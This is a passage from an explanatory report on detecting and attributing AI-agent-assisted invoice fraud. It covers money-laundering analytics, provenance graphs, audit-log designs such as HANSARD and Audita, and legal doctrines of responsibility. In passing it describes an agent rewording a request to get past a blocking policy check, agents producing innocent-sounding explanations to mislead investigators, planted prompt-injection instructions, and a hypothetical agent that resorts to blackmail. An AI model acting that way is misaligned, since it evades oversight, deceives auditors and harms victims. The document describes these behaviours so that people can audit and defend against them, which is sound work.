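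A search designed for one payment pattern can do poorly on others. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tests a score designed around scatter-gather. In one test on fan-in patterns, the basic score had a 64.6 percent chance of ranking a random laundering case above a random innocent one, compared with 97.5 percent for a graph neural network and 50 percent for guessing. A graph neural network learns from labelled examples. It gives each account a numerical description and repeatedly updates it with information from the accounts directly linked to it, so after two rounds the description reflects payments two steps away.

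### How the methods do on test data

Banks can't publish their customers' payments, so researchers often use artificial ones. Altman and colleagues, most of them at IBM, built a simulated economy in which people and companies earn wages, buy supplies and hold accounts at several banks. A few smuggle, extort or embezzle and then launder the proceeds. The simulator tags illicit money at its origin and keeps the tag through every later transfer. If A pays B $100 of criminal money, B passes $50 of it to C and C passes $25 to D, all three payments count as laundering.

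According to *SALT-GNN* (2026), the smaller of the most-used sets has about 515,000 accounts and 5.1 million transactions, of which 0.102 percent, or about one in a thousand, are laundering. Altman and colleagues trained their models on the earliest 60 percent of transactions, tuned them on the next 20 percent and tested them on the last 20 percent. They hid the account numbers so that a model could not memorise which accounts belonged to criminals.

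They scored the models with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm). A basic graph neural network scored 28.7 percent on this set. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored highest, at 63.2 percent, after the researchers gave it counts of cycles and other graph features. On a companion set with less laundering, the same two methods scored 7.9 and 27.3 percent, respectively.

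Graph networks have improved a good deal since then. In *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption*, Bilgi, Mutluergil and colleagues (October 2026) reported that a graph network they designed to run on encrypted data scored 63.7 and 30.1 percent on the same two sets. On a larger set, an older network beat it by 67.7 to 63.2 percent. The team also tested what each part of its network contributed, and the results suggest that the direction of payments matters, at least in this simulated data. On the small set with more laundering, the network's score fell to 43.1 percent when accounts drew only on their incoming payments, and to 56.3 percent when it ignored direction.

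Results on real payments are less encouraging. The Elliptic dataset, from the blockchain analytics firm Elliptic, contains real Bitcoin transactions over 49 time steps, 46,564 of them labelled licit or illicit. Several well-known papers reported that graph networks did best on this data. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) found that those papers had let the networks see the test period's connections during training, which a working detector could not do. When Maganti removed this advantage, the best graph network scored 0.689, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a random forest, another method built from decision trees, scored 0.821 without using the links. In a further experiment, the graph network scored about nine points higher with randomly shuffled links than with the real ones.

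A transaction's neighbours may still matter, because the random forest already had some of the network's information: its inputs included ready-made summaries of neighbouring transactions. The 0.821 is also probably too high. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, point out that Maganti kept Elliptic's original features, and other researchers have found that Elliptic computed some of these with information from after the training period.

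Liang and colleagues re-tested a related dataset, Elliptic++, which labels 265,354 Bitcoin addresses, 5.4 percent of them illicit. In the original evaluation, the training and test addresses came from the same months, and a random forest scored 0.846. When they trained it on addresses first seen up to March 2017 and tested it on later ones, using only information available at the time, the score fell to 0.291, with 41 percent precision and 23 percent recall. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well at 0.285. Most of the drop came from the change of dates, which suggests that the forest had learned what crime looked like in particular months. A provider that trains a detector on last year's misuse should expect a similar drop.

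Labels are the other difficulty. The simulator's labels are complete, unlike real ones, but they cover only the crimes its makers thought of. This can greatly inflate a result, as *AMLNet* (2025) shows. Huda, Foo and colleagues wrote a program that plants laundering in artificial transactions, for example by structuring (splitting a sum into parts of less than $9,500), and a detector whose inputs include signs of structuring. The detector scored 0.90 on their data. The score shows that the detector can recover patterns its makers planted, but is little evidence that it would catch launderers using other methods. Synthetic labels also can't show how many honest customers do odd things for reasons nobody simulated.

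Elliptic's labels have the opposite weakness. They come from real investigations that draw on the firm's own methods and police intelligence, according to *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026). If a detection method finds a launderer whom the investigators missed, the labels therefore won't count it as correct. Researchers testing a detector will have the simulator's problem if they write their own split tasks, and Elliptic's if they rely on accounts a provider has already banned.

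### What would stand for an account, an amount or a link

To apply these methods to agents, a provider has to decide what corresponds to each part of a bank's records.

| In a bank | In the records of an AI provider |
|---|---|
| An account | A customer account, or several accounts that seem to have the same user |
| A payment | A request to the model, or an action the agent takes with a tool |
| The amount | No direct equivalent; the provider can count requests or estimate how much each could contribute to a harm |
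| A link between accounts | Something that two sessions have in common, such as a target, a file, a password or a bank account number |
| The reporting threshold | The point at which a combination of requests is worrying enough for a person to review |
| The suspicious activity report | A written case for the provider's own investigators, who may pass it to the police or the intended victim |

The account is the easiest of these to carry over, as long as the user keeps to one account. In the invoice case, the research and drafting sessions are both in one customer's records. A scenario rule could raise an alert when a user asks for a company's suppliers and later asks for a message to that company, written as one of those suppliers, about new bank details. The rule needs both requests because each is harmless alone. It would sometimes flag legitimate work, such as an accountant tidying up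 a client's paperwork, so a reviewer would have to check the account's other activity.

If the fraudster opens a new account for each request, the provider has no history to examine and must first link the accounts. The furniture maker's name appears in both sessions, but it is a weak link because many customers' sessions mention companies. The fraudster's bank account number is a much better link because few people have a reason to mention it. If letters from twelve apparently unrelated customers contain that number, the provider has found a fan-in, in which twelve customer accounts direct money to one bank account.

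The transaction amount is the hardest part to translate. A bank can rank its alerts by dollars. An AI provider could use the number of requests, but one short letter can do the furniture maker more harm than a thousand long conversations about gardening. Any score for potential harm is a judgement, usually made by another model, about what someone might do with the answer, and the fraudster can influence it by rewording the request.

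Reporting a suspicious series of prompts is also less straightforward than reporting suspicious transactions. Every bank in a country sends its reports to the same unit, which can notice that two banks are worried about one person. For prompts, there is much less agreement about who should receive a report or what the recipient should do with it.

### Money leaves a balance and information does not

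The analogy with banking is weakest where banks rely on money being conserved. Apart from interest and charges, an account's closing balance equals its opening balance plus what came in, minus what went out. If one of the launderer's intermediaries starts with $500, receives $9,000 and ends with $700, the bank knows that $8,800 has left, even if the record of the onward payment is missing. It can then look for an account that received about that sum. This is flow matching, and the condition that separated the launderer from the builder was a version of it.

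Watching accounts over time has limits even for money. A bank can follow funds only through accounts whose records it can see, so it loses track of them when they are withdrawn as cash or sent abroad. Some simulators omit this problem. *AMLgentex* (2025) criticises an earlier one, AMLSim, for modelling a closed system in which no money enters or leaves.

Information can't be matched across accounts the way money can. After the research agent delivers its profile of the furniture maker, the provider's records are the same whether the fraudster uses it, sends copies to five accomplices or forgets about it. Nothing has left the account, so no sum has to turn up elsewhere. The fraudster can also translate the profile or retype the two useful lines. When a launderer changes dollars into francs, the exchange rate still links the two amounts, but no rate links a supplier profile to the letter that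 somebody writes with its help.

A provider also can't add up pieces of information the way a bank adds up deposits. The harm comes from the combination, so a provider that scored each request separately and added the scores could get a low total for a dangerous pair, such as the supplier profile and the letter, and a high total for a hundred odd but unrelated requests.

The wrongdoing also starts at a different point. Laundered money is criminal from the beginning, so Altman and colleagues could tag it at its source and follow the tag. In a split task, the inputs may all be innocent. The list of suppliers could come from the furniture maker's own website, so there is nothing to tag until someone uses it for fraud. If the provider tagged everything that might later contribute to a fraud, it would tag most office work.

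Flow matching therefore doesn't carry over to the requests themselves. It still works for money, such as the payment agent's transfer to the fraudster, or the subscription fees that one card pays for several supposedly separate accounts. Distinctive information can also help link sessions. If the same stolen password appears in two sessions, they are probably related, much as a marked banknote connects two people. But the password's absence from a third session proves nothing, because information, unlike a missing banknote, doesn't have to turn up somewhere else.

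A provider can still aggregate an account's activity by judging it all together instead of adding up scores. It also needs to choose the time window carefully. American cash reports cover one business day, so a launderer can wait for the next one. A fraudster can wait three months between getting the profile and asking for the letter, and the profile will lose little of its value.

Peer comparison doesn't depend on conservation. A provider can compare the account of a self-described timber merchant with those of other small merchants, and notice that the other merchants don't write on behalf of twelve companies. The method needs customers whose work is fairly regular, but many people use one AI account for tax questions, school essays and love letters. It also does little against an intruder who resembles an honest professional, as the attackers in the espionage campaign resembled security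 testers.

Network shape also carries over, because an arrow can show that one session's output went into another without implying that anything left the first. A program that splits a job among several agents and collects the results produces a scatter-gather. But coding assistants that use helper agents constantly produce the same shape, so it is much weaker evidence in agent traffic than in a bank. The analyst can't tell harmful cases from ordinary ones by the share of money passed on, as with the builder and the launderer, and has to read the sessions. Often the provider can't draw the arrows, because the results pass between sessions outside its systems, as they did in the espionage campaign.

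## View three: record the chain so that it can be reconstructed

Identity checks and monitoring will both miss some frauds. The third group, many of whom come from computer forensics, therefore wants systems to keep enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct the chain of events after the harm. *Auditable Agents* argues that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", which means a system must produce and protect the evidence an auditor will need.

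Evidence has to be recorded before anyone knows that it matters. The paper's example is a company agent that reads customer records and then sends an email disclosing something it shouldn't have. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, that the agent changed the wording, and that a human approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed procedure or worked around it. The paper therefore allows three answers to whether an agent complied with a rule: yes, no and undecidable. If the log has no field for approvals, the answer for any rule about approvals is "undecidable", however many events the log contains.

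Investigators already do this kind of reconstruction for computer break-ins and for stolen cryptocurrency.

### Working back from an altered file

A provenance graph records events as a network whose links show what influenced what. On a single computer, the nodes are programs, files and network connections, and a link appears when one affects another, for example when a program reads a file. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigation, counts the 2003 tool BackTracker among the early work of this kind. An administrator gives BackTracker a detection point, such as an altered file. The tool then reads the log from latest event to earliest and adds each event that could have affected something already in the graph early enough to influence the detection point.

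BackTracker's developers tried it on a computer they had left open to attract intruders, after noticing that someone had replaced the login program. The log covered 24 hours and contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing backwards cut this to 5,281 objects, and filtering cut it to 24. The remaining graph showed that an intruder had come in through the web server and downloaded a malicious program. One of the developers, an unwitting intermediary in the attack, had later found the strange file and run it out of curiosity, which replaced the login program.

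The filtering was necessary because almost everything on a computer can appear to depend on everything else. On the developers' machine, each command window read a shared history file when it opened and wrote to it when it closed, so every session seemed to depend on all the earlier ones. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) gives the rule that causes this. An event from *u*₂ to *v*₂ at time *t*₂ depends on an event from *u*₁ to *v*₁ at time *t*₁ if *v*₁ = *u*₂ and *t*₁ < *t*₂. A program that reads a hundred files and then writes one therefore links the new file to all hundred, even if it copied from only one, a problem researchers call dependency explosion.

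Filters and weights reduce the clutter, but they can also remove a link the investigator needs. Missing records are also a problem because a search that follows links stalls where there is no link, as *SherAgent* points out. The bookkeeping firm has no records of the events before the letter, which happened on other companies' machines, so it can trace the payment back only that far.

### Following stolen coins

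Bitcoin investigators have almost the reverse problem. The blockchain, a public ledger, records every transaction but identifies the parties only by address, and one person can have any number of addresses.

*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) grouped Bitcoin addresses by evidence of shared control. If one payment draws on coins from several addresses, the sender must be able to sign for all of them, so the addresses probably have the same owner. The researchers then made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services to learn some of their addresses. Once they knew who owned one address, they could attribute its whole group to that owner. They concluded that an agency with subpoena power would be well placed to find out who was paying whom, largely because a few exchanges handled so much of the traffic.

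Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) report in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* that police rely heavily on this grouping rule, but researchers have rarely checked it against reliable data. *Ghost Clusters*, by Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, provides one check. It compares the attributions of Chainalysis, the largest blockchain-tracing company, with data from three illicit services that the authorities had seized. Thomson Reuters reported that Chainalysis had identified 25, 79 and 95 percent of the sampled addresses, with false positive rates of 0.15 percent or less. Investigators could therefore largely trust a match, but they could conclude little from the lack of one, at least for the service with 25 percent coverage.

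Grouping shows who controls an address. To follow stolen money through that address, investigators also need a rule for how to treat stolen coins that mix with clean ones. For example, if a wallet contains 3 stolen coins and 7 clean ones and the owner spends 5, the rule determines how many of those 5 count as stolen.

| Rule | The 5 coins spent | The 5 coins left | Total that counts as stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
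| Poison: any mixing taints everything | 5 stolen | 5 stolen | 10 |
| Haircut: every coin is 30 percent stolen | 1.5 stolen | 1.5 stolen | 3 |
| First in, first out, if the stolen coins arrived first | 3 stolen, 2 clean | 5 clean | 3 |
| First in, first out, if the clean coins arrived first | 5 clean | 3 stolen, 2 clean | 3 |

When 3 coins are stolen, the poison rule can end up counting 10 as tainted. The haircut rule keeps the total at 3 but spreads it across more and more coins. *Tendrils of Crime* (Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson, 2019) tested both rules on large thefts committed in 2014. By 2017, over nine in ten active wallets counted as tainted, too many for the list to be much use to a victim who wants the money back.

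First in, first out comes from Clayton's case, an English judgment of 1816. After a bank failed, the court matched the earliest withdrawals from an account with the earliest deposits. In *Making Bitcoin Legal*, Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed applied this rule to the theft of 46,653 bitcoins from the hosting company Linode in 2012. Under this rule, the theft had tainted 371,544 addresses by 2016, compared with 2,694,051 under the haircut rule. An investigator can also use first in, first out to trace a coin on offer today back to the crime it came from. The haircut rule doesn't allow this because it loses the information about which coins went where.

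The court chose a convention to settle which deposits had left the account, rather than discovering which ones really had. Investigators who divide responsibility among several agents also have to choose a convention.

Only the poison rule makes sense for information, however. The other two divide a fixed quantity, and the fraudster doesn't use up the supplier profile by writing a letter with it. If investigators treat the profile as tainted, they must also treat everything written with its help as tainted, which causes dependency explosion again.

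### Why agents are harder to trace

An operating system can record that an agent's software sent text to a model and received text back, but not which sentence led to the payment, because no file opens and no program starts when one sentence influences another. Sardianos and colleagues argue that every word in a shared context is potentially a cause of every later action, which makes the dependency explosion worse than the one BackTracker faced.

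Reading the transcript is no substitute for recording the chain. Who&When is a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems that tests whether a judge can find the agent and the step at fault. Du and Chen (2026) report in *AUDITA* that the best language-model judges on this benchmark named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step only 14.2 percent.

The transcript may be incomplete. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) locates the problem in the harness, the code that runs between calls to the model. The harness assembles each prompt, carries out tool calls and condenses the history when it gets too long. Current logs omit important fields, and if the harness keeps only a summary of a long exchange, the sentence that led to the payment may be lost.

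The suspects may also write the log. Sardianos and colleagues consider three kinds of adversary: an outsider who plants instructions in documents that agents read, an agent that expects an investigation and produces innocent-sounding explanations, and someone who controls part of the logging system and can omit, reorder or invent entries. In the invoice case, the unwitting agents have no reason to falsify the log, but the fraudster does. If the fraudster runs the drafting agent's software on a private computer, they can falsify its local log.

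### The record that HANSARD would keep

HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues proposed in August 2026, is a design for keeping evidence when the agents and some of the loggers may be untrustworthy. The team has not built it, and the paper contains no experiments.

Before the agents start work, the company that deploys them signs and publishes a readiness profile, which lists the channels it will record and the ones it knows it won't. A court could later tell the difference between evidence that the company never promised to keep and evidence that has gone missing. Separate programs called witnesses then record events at five points that an agent can't avoid if it is to do anything at all. At the bookkeeping firm, they could capture the following:

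| Capture point | Example from the invoice case |
|---|---|
| A call to the model | The text given to the payment agent, including the letter about new bank details |
| A tool call | The bank transfer |
| A message between agents | The reading agent's report of the sum and the account number |
| A write to memory | The new bank details, saved for future payments |
| A delegation | The payment agent's request that the reading agent extract the details |

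Each witness numbers the entries on each channel in order. If the log contains entries 41, 42 and 44, entry 43 is missing, and an alarm can go off as soon as 44 arrives. Each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain after it. The witnesses regularly publish a combined fingerprint of the log, which prevents the company from quietly replacing all of it. These measures cover only channels that have a witness, so if one agent influences another through an unwatched channel, the numbering will show no gap.

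The entries form a provenance graph with more kinds of nodes than BackTracker's. The nodes include principals, agents, model calls, pieces of context, tool calls, memory entries, messages and files. The link types are *delegated*, *contextualized*, *emitted*, *invoked*, *wrote* and *read*. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour goes into the graph as text with no causal links, because such explanations often don't match what drove the behaviour.

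To limit dependency explosion, the system treats all the text that arrives from one source at one time as a single piece. It then looks for likely influences by comparing wording and meaning and, where investigators have access to the model's internals, by measuring how strongly each piece affected the output. These methods only suggest which pieces to investigate. To show that the letter led to the payment, investigators would have to remove the letter and run the agent again.

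Some checks can run while the agents are working. One that would suit the bookkeeping firm raises an alarm when an agent saves something from an untrusted source to memory without a recorded step to verify it, as the payment agent does when it accepts new bank details from a letter. The firm could then hold the payment until a person had called the timber merchant.

### Replaying events with an agent removed

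To find out what caused a harm, HANSARD's investigators would rerun the recorded events with one agent missing. They would need the version of each model, its random settings and every response from outside tools. During the replay, the tools return their recorded responses, so no real money moves. The other agents get nothing from the missing agent and can make up for its absence.

Let *v*(*X*) be the probability of the harm in a full replay minus its probability with *X* removed. If the loss occurs in all of 100 full replays and in 5 of 100 replays without the drafting agent, then *v* for the drafting agent is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If a standby agent writes the letter whenever the drafting agent is missing, *v* falls to zero. Investigators can then keep the standby inactive, as it was in the original run, and replay the chain without the drafting agent. The loss no longer occurs, so the drafting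 agent counts as a cause. Investigators report how many other agents they had to hold to their original behavior. They also have to state how far they searched, because failing to find that an agent was a cause doesn't prove that it wasn't.

Sardianos and colleagues limit what investigators may conclude to what the evidence can support:

| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story that fits the log | A hypothesis, but no finding |
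| E1 | A sealed log from one witness, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | A description of the recorded events, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | The same, plus replay results with their margin of error and the extent of the search | A claim about what caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, plus independent witnesses in separately controlled systems | A claim that names a principal |

They expect most real investigations to reach only E1. In the invoice case, the bookkeeping firm could reach E2 by itself, showing that the letter caused the payment. To name the fraudster, investigators would need matching records from the mail service and probably the AI provider. Under the design, each company publishes fingerprints of its log and discloses the contents only under legal process. The fingerprints would prove the companies hadn't altered their logs, but investigators would still have to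 know which companies to ask.

Investigators also can't replay the fraudster's decisions, so they can't tell whether the fraudster would have given up or used another service if the mail service had refused to send the letter. For models that run on a provider's servers, they may not be able to replay even the agents' part, because providers can change a model without notice. Sardianos and colleagues accept that in such cases the evidence should stay below E2. They call the question of when a replay is valid the largest gap in the design.

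### A number for attribution laundering

The first section described three mail agents that each send the fraudulent letter, so that no single one is a but-for cause. Holding agents to what they did doesn't help here, because what they did was send the letter. For such cases, HANSARD compares the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The synergy residual is

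*ρ* = (*v*(*A*) − Σ *v*({*a*})) / *v*(*A*),

where *A* is the whole set of agents, the sum runs over each agent *a* in it, and *v*(*A*) must be greater than zero.

If two interchangeable mail agents both send the letter, removing either one changes nothing, so each has an effect of 0. Removing both prevents the loss, so *v*(*A*) is 1. The residual is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, its highest possible value. An investigator would learn that the combination caused the harm even though neither agent was necessary. Spreading the act over more mail agents would not lower the residual.

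Suppose the loss requires three agents, one to write the letter, one to send it and one to pay. Removing any one of them prevents the loss, so each has an effect of 1. Removing all three prevents the same single loss, so *v*(*A*) is also 1. The residual is (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. In general, with *n* necessary agents the residual is 1 − *n*.

The residual therefore doesn't flag a split task when all the parts are needed. Attribution laundering gives several agents the same part, but in this split task each agent has a different part and is a but-for cause, so replay would easily find them all. The agents don't know the task's purpose, and the formula doesn't measure knowledge. An honest invoice that passed through the same three agents would have the same causal structure, with a residual of −2 for the payment.

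A real operation might combine the two arrangements. Suppose one agent drafts the letter, three interchangeable mail agents each send it and one agent pays. The drafting and payment agents have effects of 1 and the mail agents have effects of 0, so the residual is (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. That value looks like an ordinary chain's, although the fraudster has laundered the sending. The residual for the three mail agents alone is 1, but an investigator would have to suspect them before calculating it. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves on such mixtures. They also warn that an automatic check for laundering would flag the duplicate agents that companies often run for reliability.

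The rest of the record is more useful for establishing knowledge. Because a witness keeps the text of each model call, investigators could read what the mail agent had been given when it sent the letter. The record can't rule out that a capable model guessed the purpose, but it can show that nobody told it. HANSARD would then pass accountability along the delegation links from agents to their principals, giving weight to what each could have foreseen and controlled. For the mail agent, those links lead to the fraudster's account.

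### Methods that researchers have tested

*Auditable Agents* reports measurements of one part of such a system, a program called Aegis that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, chained records. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. HANSARD would have more overhead because it would record more kinds of events and also run replays, but the result suggests that records can be sealed without much delay. Aegis recorded the agent that made each call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call. When logs are missing altogether, signals planted in the agents' text can reveal part of the chain.

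Replay has had less testing. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction, looks up the order, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent has already made. To find where the agent made that decision, Shah's tool makes the model choose again at each step and runs the rest of the task many times from there. Choosing again at an early step changes everything after it, so unimportant early steps can appear to matter. The tool therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice makes a clear difference to the outcome.

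The problem behind the residual of −2 also arises in Shah. If a failure requires two bad steps, each looks fully responsible when measured with the other left bad, so their effects add up to about 2. Shah corrects this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages each step's contribution over every possible combination of the other steps, which gives two equally necessary steps half each. In an artificial example with a known total of 0.91, Shah's tool assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two necessary steps and about 0 to a third, irrelevant step. Shah tested accuracy only on such artificial cases, using simulated tools that had no side effects.

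A single rerun can also succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance fixed 6.90 percent of them. It therefore measures a correction's effect as the difference in success rates between continuations with and without the correction.

Du and Chen's system, Audita, is the closest thing to a tested counterpart of HANSARD. Agents sign every message they send each other and cite the earlier messages they are acting on, so the links in the graph come from the agents themselves. The software discards messages whose effects never reached the harm and replays the rest to test which made a difference. It reports causal involvement separately from breach of duty. It labels an agent that faithfully passes on someone else's content a "conduit", and it never finds an agent culpable if that agent kept to its registered duties, however much it contributed.

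Du and Chen tried this on teams of agents solving school mathematics problems, with errors, some of which they had planted. They scored each method by the distance between its division of responsibility and the correct one. A language-model judge had an error of 0.589, Shapley values had 0.223 and Audita had 0.159. They also wrote 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible. The language-model judges blamed someone every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer, and Audita blamed no one. These scores probably overstate Audita's accuracy, because the correct answers use the same definitions of cause and duty as Audita. With the weakest model tested, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita.

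The guarantees also require all influence between the parties to pass through the recorded channel, but in the invoice fraud, the fraudster carries the letter between companies by hand. Inside the bookkeeping firm, Audita might correctly find that the reading agent was a conduit and that, unless someone had registered a duty to verify new bank details, the payment agent had broken no duty, but it would have no message from the fraudster to examine.

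Even a complete and accurate record doesn't stop someone from making an innocent agent look important to the harm. Du and Chen describe an insider that issues a harmful command only when a particular colleague's message is present, and cites that message in the command. The colleague becomes a but-for cause of the harm, every signature is valid, and an accurate replay confirms the causal link. Investigators can clear the colleague only by asking separately whether it breached a duty.

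### Choosing a measure of responsibility

Once investigators know the causes, they can divide responsibility in several ways. HANSARD would use Shapley values. Audita uses a degree of responsibility, which for agents that are only jointly decisive is 1 divided by the number of them. The five-agent fraud, with three interchangeable mail agents, comes out very differently under these measures:

| Agent | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley share | Degree of responsibility |
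|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | 1 | 45 percent | 1 |
| Each of the three mail agents | 0 | 3.3 percent | 1/3 |
| Payment agent | 1 | 45 percent | 1 |

Attribution laundering can dilute Shapley shares as well as hide but-for causes. An agent's Shapley share is the probability that, when the agents are removed one at a time in a random order, its removal is the first to prevent the loss. A mail agent's removal does this only if all three mail agents are removed before the other two agents. That happens in one order out of ten, so the mail agents together get 10 percent. A single mail agent would have got a third, so by using three the fraudster has cut the share that falls on the sending by more than two thirds.

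Smaller choices also affect how responsibility is assigned. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested a standard definition of cause on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. The definition often lacked two properties that the researchers thought it should have. When they corrected for this, the players' degrees of responsibility changed in total by up to 50 to 112 percent, depending on the attribution method. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compared several ways of dividing blame and concluded that none was best, because the desirable properties conflict. In Audita's tests, changing only the registered duties, and not the causal facts, reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8 percent of cases.

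Human opinion doesn't settle the choice either. Sardianos and colleagues report that *Responsibility in multi-agent sequential decision-making* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared formal measures with the judgments of human participants, and no measure matched them consistently. That is one reason HANSARD would give a court the evidence and the numbers but no verdict. Du and Chen likewise intend their results as an input to legal judgment. In Clayton's case, too, the bank's books had recorded every deposit and withdrawal, and a judge chose the rule.

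## View four: assign legal responsibility even where the chain is broken

People in the fourth group see no reason to wait until investigators can replay events, because judges have assigned blame without replays for centuries. HANSARD's designers expect most investigations to fall well short of the evidence needed to name a principal. The fourth group thinks courts can often assign responsibility with less evidence, because the law already has rules for people who act through unwitting others.

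Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer intent from conduct, impute it from one person to another and sometimes rely on a fiction, so legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's state of mind. On this view, an AI agent doesn't need a mind for courts to attribute its conduct to human principals under the existing rules on agency, employment, companies and contracts made by software.

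We can test this view on three kinds of party in the invoice case. The fraudster is the instigator. The bookkeeping firm, which used the payment agent, is a deployer, meaning a company that puts an agent to work. The AI provider ran the model that produced the supplier profile and the letter. The law is clearest about the instigator, who is also the hardest of the three to find.

### Acting through someone who doesn't know

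Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is treated as having committed it. Krook (2026) gives the old case of Saunders and Archer as an example in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a study based mainly on English law. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. The doctrine joins his wife's act to his intent, so one person doesn't have to supply both.

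The American equivalent, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they or another person did it directly (*Principals*, United States Code, 2011). The words "or another", which Congress added in 1951, help prosecutors charge people who cause crimes that only certain parties can commit, such as a bank's failure to file a report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), the section requires only one guilty party and applies even if the intermediary doesn't understand the nature of their own conduct. It does require a completed offence, so if the payment agent had called the timber merchant and paid nobody, prosecutors would have to bring another charge, such as wire fraud, which covers a scheme whether or not it succeeds.

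The doctrine developed around human intermediaries, but it probably covers software too. The official notes to § 2(b) refer to an "innocent agent or instrumentality", and an instrumentality can be a thing. A court that rejected this reading would most likely call the agent a tool. The fraudster would still be guilty, but of committing the crime directly, like someone who forges an invoice on a printer. The Max Planck Institute's research project *AI Crime* argues that AI agents fit neither of criminal law's two categories, person and thing. But the difficult cases it identifies are those without a culpable human, and the invoice fraud has one.

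Innocent agency works less well when an agent goes beyond what the instigator wanted. Suppose the fraudster tells the mail agent to get the invoice paid, and the agent blackmails a bookkeeper. Prosecutors would have to show that the fraudster willfully caused the blackmail. Criminal law has traditionally targeted a technology's operator, as Just Security notes, but that becomes harder to justify as systems diverge from their instructions. Krook proposes holding users liable for a further crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. That rule comes from a 1985 case, and the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so the law covers fewer of these cases than Krook suggests.

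The doctrine mostly protects the deployer and the provider. American law requires an accomplice to know about the crime early enough to walk away, and English law requires an accomplice to know the "essential matters" of the offence. The bookkeeping firm knew about an invoice, and the provider had records of two ordinary requests. To convict either company, prosecutors would have to show that it knew more than any one employee knew or any one session contained.

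### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes assigned responsibility to a company by combining the knowledge of its employees. The best-known case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at one of the bank's branches, handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more, and left with the total in cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

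The judges rejected the bank's argument that the rules gave no fair warning that several cheques could add up to one reportable withdrawal. The regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of cash, and the cash had changed hands once on each visit.

It was harder to decide whether the bank had broken the law willfully. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would convict it for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide their work and could otherwise plead ignorance of what their staff collectively knew.

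To convict the bank, the jury had to find, in addition to combined knowledge, either that an employee had willfully failed to file or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. A former teller testified that a head teller had once chosen not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff had also speculated that McDonough was a bookie. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts, each a felony because the withdrawals came to more than $100,000 within twelve months. It acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers, so no individual was convicted. The appeal judges upheld the verdict against the bank.

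The case is a weaker precedent for split tasks than the jury instruction makes it look, because at least one head teller apparently knew both what McDonough was doing and that the bank had to report it. The jury may not have needed to combine what different employees knew. Some later judges have resisted combining knowledge this way. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a False Claims Act verdict against the contractor SAIC because the trial judge had let jurors combine employees' knowledge to find that the company had knowingly made false claims.

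In the invoice case, the instruction would affect the bookkeeping firm most. Suppose one clerk had heard from the timber merchant that its bank details were unchanged, while another supervised the payment agent. Together they knew the letter was false. Their combined knowledge would help the furniture maker in a lawsuit, but it would not prove that the firm intended fraud.

The instruction would do little against the AI provider. Even if one reviewer had seen the supplier profile and another the letter, their combined knowledge would still fit an honest timber merchant, because neither knew who owned the new bank account. Usually nobody at the provider has read either session, and stored text is not an employee's knowledge. This also creates an odd incentive for companies to replace clerks with agents, since a company that did so might "know" less in law despite having more on record. Gervais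 and Nay's functional approach to intent would give courts a reason to resist that result. The doctrine is irrelevant to a lone fraudster, but it could matter if the instigator were a company whose employees each ordered one part.

Other countries attribute knowledge to companies differently. English criminal law has traditionally looked to a company's "controlling mind and will", which in practice means a few directors and senior managers. The clerks' knowledge would therefore count for little. Krook prefers an Australian approach called systems intentionality, under which a company's policies and practices can reveal its state of mind. Under that approach, an AI developer that released an agent with hardly any testing could count as reckless even if no individual had foreseen the harm.

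### Choosing not to find out

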